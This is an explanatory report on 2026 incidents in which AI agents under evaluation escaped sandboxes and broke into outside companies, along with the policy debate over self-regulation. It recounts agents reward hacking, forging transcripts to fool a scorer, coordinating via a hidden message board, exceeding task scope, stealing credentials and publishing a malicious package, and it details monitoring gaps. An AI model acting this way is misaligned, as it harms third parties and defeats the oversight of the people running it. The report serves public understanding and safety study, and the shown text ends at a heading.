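# Have AI companies lost control of their products, and can they regulate themselves?

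## What is being claimed, and what the words mean

In the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI systems they were testing had broken into the computers of other organisations. In the largest case, OpenAI's systems got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, Anthropic and Meta then reported that their systems had also hacked companies, after mistakenly getting internet access during tests. The disclosures set off a political dispute, mostly in the United States, about whether the companies have lost control of what they build and whether governments can leave them to regulate themselves.

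On 10 August Sanders (2026), the independent senator from Vermont, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that almost every day brought a new story about "how your companies are losing control". He said OpenAI had "lost control of an AI model" in July, and that Anthropic's and Meta's models had "similarly escaped their control". He quoted a promise from each company to pause or stop development if the dangers outgrew its safety measures, asked all three to keep their word, and said the Senate would act if they did not. On 3 September Sen. Bernie Sanders's office went further and announced, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

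In a three-sentence statement posted on 14 September, Warnock (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote, "We cannot rely on them to regulate themselves." He did not mention a loss of control or any incident.

Two days later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined 19 other organisations and five individuals in a letter to Senate leaders. The signatories combine the two complaints. They cite the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and argue that "tech companies cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on safety. They want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. They also accuse the companies of releasing products that endanger users and of not being fully open about what happened with unreleased models.

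The charge has spread beyond these three texts. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, used a Senate hearing to call for new AI rules and promote a bill making firms liable for attacks by their systems, which put him at odds with much of his party. The state legislators Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, were milder and treated the incidents as a warning. More than 1,300 technology employees signed an open letter asking governments to regulate the pace and safety of AI development, according to TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026). In late November, Mills's *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (2026) reported new demands from senior Democrats, and in early December, VandeHei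 and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

A person can hold either of the two claims without the other, though people tend to state them together. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, written before the summer's disclosures, Goldstein accepted that the companies were releasing technology that can evade human control, and complained that the industry gets to "grade its own homework". Goldstein still concluded that the companies must take the lead, because Washington looked years away from agreeing on anything. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), by contrast, object to "loss of control" as a description of the OpenAI incident in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They see the incident as a failure of corporate oversight,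 the kind liability law exists for, and worry that talk of uncontrollable machines turns it into "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes".

### Agents, sandboxes and evaluations

The systems in question are AI agents, which perform tasks independently on a user's behalf (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). An agent may use the same AI model as a chatbot, but a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent acts through tools. The model writes a command, a program around it runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This can continue for many steps with no person reading along. The operator is the person or company that sets the task and grants the permissions.

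An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and developers run many of them before release. To measure hacking skill, for instance, a tester can give an agent a program with a known weakness and see whether the agent exploits it. Testers run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox through a software vulnerability.

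The usual explanation for why an agent would leave a test involves reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) defines as improving a formal score without achieving the designer's intended objective. A student who steals the answer key is doing much the same. Researchers can provoke this behaviour deliberately. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, describes a benchmark called ImpossibleBench whose tasks contradict their own automatic tests, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. Reward hacking mainly makes the measurement unreliable when the sandbox works, but it also affects other people when the shortcut goes through their computers.

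Reward hacking is one form of misalignment, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developer intends. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misalignment from loss of control. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but a misaligned one may also stay under control if the safety measures around it are good enough, as when an agent cheats but is contained in a sealed sandbox.

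Much of the public evidence about such events comes from incident reports, which are published accounts of one event, usually by the company or tester involved. Adding up these reports gives a count, but calculating a rate also requires a denominator, the number of runs or uses in which an incident could have happened.

### Three meanings of "lost control"

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of "loss of control", and other industries did not supply one. In the nuclear field, the phrase can refer to a runaway chain reaction or to a lost radioactive source.

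The same event can count as loss of control under one definition and not under another. Stix and colleagues describe a coding system that wiped an entire production database although its instructions forbade any changes. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The wiped database arguably qualifies, since nobody was reliably directing the system. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, required "no clear path to regaining control", and in the database case regaining control was simple. The definition in Hawley's 2025 bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal is looser than either, and includes a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended.

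Definitions of losing control differ partly in whose control they mean. Uuk and colleagues say control is lost when the developer can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A system could meet the first definition and still be far from meeting the second.

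It helps to split the phrase into three.

An agent takes an *out-of-scope action* when it causes an effect its operator did not approve, whatever the agent's motive. Bouke also separates the attempt from the effect. If an agent tries to reach a forbidden server and a firewall blocks it, the agent has attempted an out-of-scope action but has not taken one. Some researchers call even one such effect a loss of control. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), for example, uses the term for an unauthorised external effect that occurs while an agent pursues a legitimate task.

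A *temporary loss of control* is a period in which agents act out of scope and the developer does not know of it or has not stopped it. It differs from a single bad command in how long it lasts and in the developer's not knowing about it. An agent that deletes a file and sets off an alarm a second later has acted out of scope, but the developer has hardly lost control of it. If agents work for days inside someone else's systems and no one at the company notices, the developer has little control over them.

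A *lasting loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Much of the older literature on AI risk is about this state, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reserves the phrase for it, on the ground that catastrophic cases need their own kind of emergency planning. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes the view that control can also be lost gradually, through drift and dependency, as AI systems displace people from running society. On this view, no single event marks the loss, so an incident report could not establish whether it had happened.

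Sanders's letter shifts between these meanings. The past-tense "lost control of an AI model" describes a temporary loss, while the closing appeal to stop building "machines that humans cannot control" describes a lasting one. The July events may well establish a temporary loss, but they cannot by themselves establish a lasting one, because people did halt the agents. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) seems right that stopping this incident does not assure that humans will keep control of more capable systems, and right not to predict a severe loss.

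Stix and colleagues warn that unclear terms make "crying wolf" over minor events more likely and early warning signs harder to recognise.

The word "products" also needs care, because the July incidents took place during the companies' own tests, where the developer is also the operator. The developer builds the sandbox, sets the permissions and holds the logs, so it is best placed to prevent trouble, which outsiders are very unlikely to see. Customers operate a released product in settings the developer did not choose, and the people harmed may at least know that something happened. ARI and its co-signatories treat the two situations separately, complaining about dangerous products in one sentence and about secrecy over unreleased models in the next. They also point to a stage in between, when a company uses a model internally before selling it. A break-in during a test is evidence about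 how a company runs its laboratory, but weaker evidence that the version on sale will do the same. A safe product is equally weak evidence that the laboratory is well run.

### Who writes, checks and enforces the rules

Self-regulation means that companies set, monitor and enforce rules on themselves, alone or through an industry body. The simplest form is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. The promises in Sanders's letter are voluntary commitments. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to build larger models outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each said they would halt development at a "critical" level of danger under certain conditions. Companies usually put such promises in a frontier safety framework, a document in which they describe which dangerous capabilities they test for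 and what they will do if they find them.

"Self-regulation" covers three separate jobs, and different people can hold each one.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's frontier safety framework | The company | The company, sometimes with evaluators it invites | The company |
| The industry coalition that Goldstein proposes | Leading companies together | The companies, through common testing protocols | Goldstein names nobody |
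| The law that ARI and its co-signatories want | The government | Independent auditors, compulsorily | The government |

Actual arrangements often mix self-regulation with outside regulation. California's Senate Bill 53, as Stix and colleagues note, already counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify, respond to and report. So the American companies already had some legal obligations in the summer of 2026, and the dispute is about how much of each job should move outside the company.

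### From the incidents to the conclusion

None of the three statements from August and September explains why these incidents would show that companies cannot regulate themselves. The argument seems to need five premises.

1. *Agents acted out of scope, and for a time the companies did not know or did not stop them.* The best evidence would be logs showing when the first out-of-scope action occurred, when someone noticed and when it ended. The premise weakens if staff noticed almost at once, or if the testers had in fact permitted the actions.

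2. *The companies' own rules were the main thing standing between the agents and other people's computers.* It would support this if no law told developers how to isolate a dangerous test. There is a complication in Sanders's own letter, which calls the hack "a clear violation of federal law". If a binding law already forbade the result, the incident happened in spite of that law as well as in spite of the companies' promises. The reply would be that a law against hacking does not say how to build a sandbox.

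3. *The incidents happened because those rules were too weak, or because the companies did not follow them.* An investigation could support this by showing that a company knew of a gap and left it open to save time. According to The Decoder, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the planned fixes would reach the root cause. METR's own first review was narrower than that, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out. The UN panel's reading cuts both ways. It finds that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, which points to the companies' conduct. It also fears that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, and a company could follow excellent rules and still not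 know how to fix that.

4. *Rules that outsiders write, check and enforce would have prevented the incidents, or made them rarer or shorter.* This is the premise that nobody states, and the argument leans on it heavily. To support it, one would want a specific rule, such as an outside inspection of the sandbox before a hacking test, and reason to think the inspector would have caught the flaw. A record of similar rules working in other industries would help too. Evidence that the flaw was unknown to everyone would count against it, as would evidence that regulators lack the skill. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer whom the International Bar Association interviewed, supports stronger accountability and yet says that governments do not have the developers' technical expertise.

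5. *What went wrong in these tests will go wrong again where more is at stake.* Repeated failures after the companies had promised fixes would support this, especially across several companies. A sustained improvement would weaken it. After the incidents OpenAI announced stricter alignment requirements and more isolated sandboxes, while Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts. If such measures work, they are evidence *for* self-regulation, though a defender would still have to explain why it took a break-in to produce them.

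Some proponents do not need the fourth premise to reach their conclusion. Hawley's liability bill would make firms pay for the damage their agents do, whether or not a regulator could have foreseen it. The coalition's complaint about secrecy supports outside checking even if no outside rule would have stopped any of the agents, because the public cannot judge how well companies regulate themselves if the companies decide what the public sees.

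## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Critics of the AI companies cite the break-in at Hugging Face more than any other case, and it is unusually well documented. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and three outside researchers published a 91-page one. Two of the researchers were employees of METR, a research organisation, and the third was the chief scientist of another, Redwood Research. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two reports. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents did and wrote between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI is the only detailed source for most of what happened before and after those dates, including what its staff knew.

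### The first warnings

OpenAI trained and tested its agents in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. The agents still sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, an internal package store that downloads software and keeps copies of it. Agents in separate sandboxes used the same store and login, and the store could reach the internet.

On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not open. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, leaving a file there in the process. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the store asking whether anyone had it. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared login already let them write files, so they did not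 have to hack anything to do this.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet, partly with the help of the notes. That same day, agents in an unrelated research run found six Hugging Face login tokens that users had left exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July break-in that made the news, but its agents were already using strangers' accounts about six weeks earlier.

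Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw part of this when it observed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that staff did not notice for weeks. OpenAI's later account is worse in one way, because a team noticed about two weeks after the first note and the activity continued, with a short break, for more than seven weeks after that.

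Another warning came a month later. On 26 June, agents in a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, gave themselves administrator rights over the package store. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the store to pass messages to each other and to move across the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run, and OpenAI gives no reason for that advice.

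Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. Responders looked into the outage the next day, found an administrator account that no employee had created, and shut the store down. OpenAI closed the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, withdrew the shared login, rebuilt the store and told the software's maker about the flaw. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

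Nobody connected the outage with what the team had seen in May, which OpenAI blames on weak escalation. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary it published alongside the technical report, OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the July response. In late August it was still reviewing how this had happened. OpenAI promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run, so the old rules presumably left some of this unclear. It also observes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Perhaps the July responders saw only a compromised server and repaired it, while another team knew that agents were cooperating.

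That would explain the May sighting but not the alert of 27 June, when the on-call responders identified the message board themselves. Eight days later, the leaders of the response apparently did not know about it. OpenAI's two texts also differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary that they "should have".

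Rebuilding the store deleted the messages and closed one route, but it did not change the main model involved, a further weakness that better communication among staff might not have fixed. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were open. It later found that serious kinds of unapproved communication, such as passing data to other agents, had become more frequent over one of the training runs behind the model.

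### From a request for help to an attack

The first restarted runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began around 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet by 00:06. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, some with budgets that let them work for days. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, but without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work.

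In each ExploitGym task, an agent must retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, by exploiting a specific flaw in a target program. Some tasks cannot be completed as set because that flaw does not lead to the flag. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with such a task noticed that other agents were using the same package store and posted a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

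The agents also divided up the work. One with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents whose budgets were nearly spent and asked them to run experiments that were likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks but would produce information for everyone else. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

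On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another was running its own commands on them. In under 13 hours the agents went from a foothold on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data.

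About 700 agents took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never found the message board, but of the 533 that were active on it as the attack began, more than 90% joined in. OpenAI kept some of the launch figures confidential, so outsiders can't calculate exactly what share of all the agents took part.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but suspect that an external process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not knowingly help end the attack.

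### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. It ended the attack two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It wrote that the attack was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*). OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

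By then OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the company's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity around the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store of credentials, including some belonging to the monitoring tool itself, and took full control of a machine that the package store ran on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that in a separate run that day, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

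On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, and that its investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

So the alert that exposed the break-in was about other actions, which the agents had aimed at OpenAI's own systems. If they had left those systems alone that weekend, Hugging Face might have worked out whose agents they were before OpenAI did.

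### Answers, or the thing that checked the answers

The first reports gave a simple motive. In July, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) said the agents wanted "to steal the answers" to their test. OpenAI's August summary is similar, naming attempts to cheat "by looking up solutions online" as a primary cause.

Wijk and colleagues found that by the time the agents attacked Hugging Face, they already had a method for producing the flag for any task. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the report, says they needed four hours to find it. But agents had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would go through their transcripts, the step-by-step records of their work, and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. They spent most of their later effort trying to fool this scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face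 mainly to learn how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they had.

The evidence for this motive comes from the agents' chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. The investigators had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose one main motive, it picked the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. These percentages are rough, because the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely and warn that the two motives are often hard to separate. But the ranking fits the order of events, since the agents already had the flags when they attacked.

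OpenAI does not really dispute this. Its summary later also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face because of the scorer, days after they had the correct flag. Still, the remedy depends on which motive comes first. If the agents were after answers, hiding the answers better would remove most of their reason to attack, but if they were after the scorer, an extra check might give them another target.

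The scorer is also why the agents tried to conceal what they did. They developed ways to make a transcript show a different command or result from the real one. Wijk and colleagues found such alterations in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or about 7%. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, though better forgeries would have been harder to find. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about fooling automated checks rather than people.

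The two reports seem to conflict on whether agents tampered with the records used to check their work. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues write that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, but neither report establishes whether they do.

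Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI quotes several that refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that such reservations rarely changed what an agent did. They found between three and six agents that even considered alerting a human, and none did.

### What OpenAI says went wrong

OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt one another's goals. The evidence is strongest for persistence. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to use the board.

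Training had made some of this worse. OpenAI found that it had accidentally rewarded the behaviour in some cases. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded for the copy. During one of the training runs for the main model, agents probed their surroundings for forbidden routes increasingly often.

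OpenAI also admits that it had not extended its protections to these tests. Its monitors, which read agents' chains of thought and flag trouble, covered much of its other work but were not running here. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is somewhat weakened because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident, so the comparison may partly test them on material used to improve them. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the responders who received the alert of 27 June let the run continue.

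### How much the outside investigation can bear

METR and Redwood took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues note in METR's copy of the report that Greenblatt was contracting with METR, so the report came from one team rather than two organisations checking each other.

OpenAI had planned for the team to spend two days on site, then invited it back twice, for six days in all. The extra days changed the findings. Until the third visit, the team had about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the agents' activity. On that visit it received most of the rest and discovered that agents had altered some of the records. More time on site might have revealed more.

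The final dataset looks nearly complete for the period it covers. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action behind 93 and believe they identified the agent behind another six.

The limits on dates and questions did more damage. OpenAI defined the period, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how OpenAI handled the incident or whether its planned fixes would help. The team therefore did not check OpenAI's account of the late-May sighting, the advice of 27 June or the hours after the alert on 19 July, which bear most directly on whether the company had control. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to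 validate key findings, but they were working for OpenAI, and its technical report does not specify which findings they validated. The narrow scope also excluded a message board that OpenAI agents had built in May on a German programming wiki and that outsiders found in late August, according to The Next Web.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It capped quotations from the agents' reasoning at thirty; the private version had over a hundred. It commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. In return, the investigators could print a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had cut anything important. According to the statement, OpenAI had cut nothing important apart from the cuts marked in the text.

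The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers too. The investigators therefore could not do the obvious experiment of putting the model in a similar test without the impossible tasks to see whether it still looked for a way out.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. Sol had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make explicit that an agent had deceptively given a malicious code change an innocent-looking label. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

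This weakness matters less for the number of messages, which comes from fairly mechanical searches of the board, and for quotations, which the investigators could spot-check. Findings that something did *not* happen depend much more on Sol's judgement and should count as provisional, such as the findings that agents rarely tried to deceive people and that no transcript hides a larger forgery.

Wijk and colleagues write that they accepted these terms because METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and because they knew their conduct might discourage the next developer from inviting outsiders in. They say these concerns influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent". Cotra still used strong language afterwards in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*,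 calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) collected critics' questions, including why the team got only six days, why OpenAI kept the earlier escapes out of scope, and why it had not shut the evaluation down once it discovered the message board. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at a policy research nonprofit, questioned whether trade secrets justify such limits. In AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, she argues that outsiders could get access at AI companies because they already get it to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

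Khlaaf seems to have the stronger argument. The investigators worry about discouraging the next company only because a company can refuse to let them in, which it could not do if inspectors had a right of entry. Even so, the voluntary visit produced findings missing from OpenAI's own report, including the number of altered transcripts.

Where OpenAI is the only source, its admissions are probably reliable. A company facing lawsuits and hearings has little reason to invent a story in which its staff recognised the message board and let the run continue, though it has more reason to leave things out.

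### Which kind of control OpenAI lost

The agents were instructed to use one specific vulnerability in their assigned target, but they broke into another company, which was out of scope on any reading of those instructions.

The events also meet the definition of a temporary loss of control. Its length depends on where one starts the clock.

| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First note between agents, 12 May | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July | 68 days |
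| First internet access through the store, 26 May | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July | 54 days |
| First breach of Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | OpenAI links the breach to its agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| Security alert, 19 July, 12:03 UTC | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 17:37 UTC | 5½ hours |

The nine days are the strongest example of lost control, because throughout them OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into another company. The two longer periods include a short break in early July, and during parts of them some staff knew that agents were communicating or getting online. On 27 June, staff apparently could have stopped the run and decided not to. That decision is a weaker example of lost control, because people could still have intervened, but it raises more doubt than the nine days do about whether a company can police itself.

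Neither report describes a lasting loss of control. OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, a day after responders began stopping the active ones. Shutting down everything connected with the model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI shut down one more version that they had missed.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The July events support that. This claim is narrower than saying nobody can stop the agents, because an agent that escapes a sandbox can still be easy to switch off if someone knows it has escaped.

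## Other incidents reported by AI developers and testers

OpenAI's admission on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and disclosed three break-ins on 30 July. By the end of September, Google, Meta, the British government's AI testers and OpenAI had disclosed further cases. Most of these agents could reach the internet without finding a flaw in a sandbox, because whoever set up the test had left it connected, by mistake or on purpose.

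### One tester, three developers

Anthropic, Google and Meta were customers of Irregular, a company that builds simulated corporate networks and measures how well a model can attack them. As in ExploitGym, the agent had to retrieve a hidden flag, here from another machine on the network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that everything was a simulation and that Claude had no internet access. The machines were in fact online, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic had also switched off the filters that block hacking in the versions of Claude it sells, as testers usually do when measuring a model's capabilities.

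In four separate runs in April, Claude Opus 4.7 could not get the flag from its assigned target and searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. It found a real company with almost the same name and attacked it.

Claude Mythos 5 read in a document that the fictional company's staff installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the agent decided to register a malicious package under it. It spent most of the session getting an account. PyPI required an email address and the email providers required a phone number, so the agent looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, failed, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic thinks that all fifteen belonged to security companies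 that install new packages to inspect them. One of them leaked its credentials, and the agent used these to get into that company's live database.

When an unreleased research model could not reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it determined that the system was unrelated to the exercise.

The agents got in through weak passwords, exposed pages and other well-known openings, which took no advanced hacking. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the break-ins until the July review, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed them either.

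Google's case came out much later. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, during an exercise run by Irregular. The exercise's fictional company again shared its name with a real one. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in a public repository in the other two. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reported that Gemini retrieved no information from them.

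Google confirmed the break-ins on Friday 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Bouke wrongly dates the disclosure to August, apparently going by a post that Irregular published on 14 August, which did not name any of the developers involved. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant laboratories in late July, so Google knew for about seven weeks before it said anything in public. Google did contact the companies affected, but it is hard to tell whether it would have disclosed the break-ins publicly if the newspaper had not reported them.

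In August, Meta disclosed an incident involving its Muse Spark model. According to Bouke's summary, in July a misconfigured environment allowed the model to reach a real system that matched the test's fictional target. Bouke found nothing on whether the model stopped by itself.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario and says its customers' later disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". That explanation fits the cases in which a made-up name turned out to belong to somebody, but not the PyPI package or the research model, since Anthropic's incidents each used a different scenario.

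Irregular gives a better explanation of why nobody noticed. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A monitor that looks for attacks is also little help when every agent is supposed to be attacking something. Still, checking whether a supposedly sealed machine could reach the internet didn't require reading the agents' transcripts. Anthropic concedes that checking this carefully before the tests began could have prevented the incidents.

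### Anthropic's second account

In July Anthropic said the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment and withdrew most of this account. It now says it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

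The researchers replayed the transcripts by restarting a model from a chosen point, sometimes after editing the evidence it had been shown, and observed what it did. When they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the PyPI incident separately, the copies rated 79% of it as probably coming from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

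The researchers then strengthened the evidence that the target was real, at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

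Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that its target was a real company with real users, but assumed the company had agreed to take part. When the researchers added a banner saying that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the real site fell from about 69% to 23%. With an explicit note from the operator, it fell to zero.

These percentages are rough because the replays are short and start from a point where the agent was already well off course, and an AI system graded most of the results. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable, and they weigh against the explanation that the agents were simply misinformed. Mythos 5 was misinformed, but better information mostly changed what it wrote rather than what it did.

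Anthropic also tested whether newer models would behave better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever the newer models caused harm, they wrote, correctly, that the setting was fake. The improvement looks real, but the 31% is not a forecast of how often Opus 5 would cause severe harm in real use.

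In July, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. The September assessment added that in one run the agent had downloaded every user's email address, pulled users' chat histories and deleted an account. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, three months before the one Anthropic had thought was the earliest.

### The British tests

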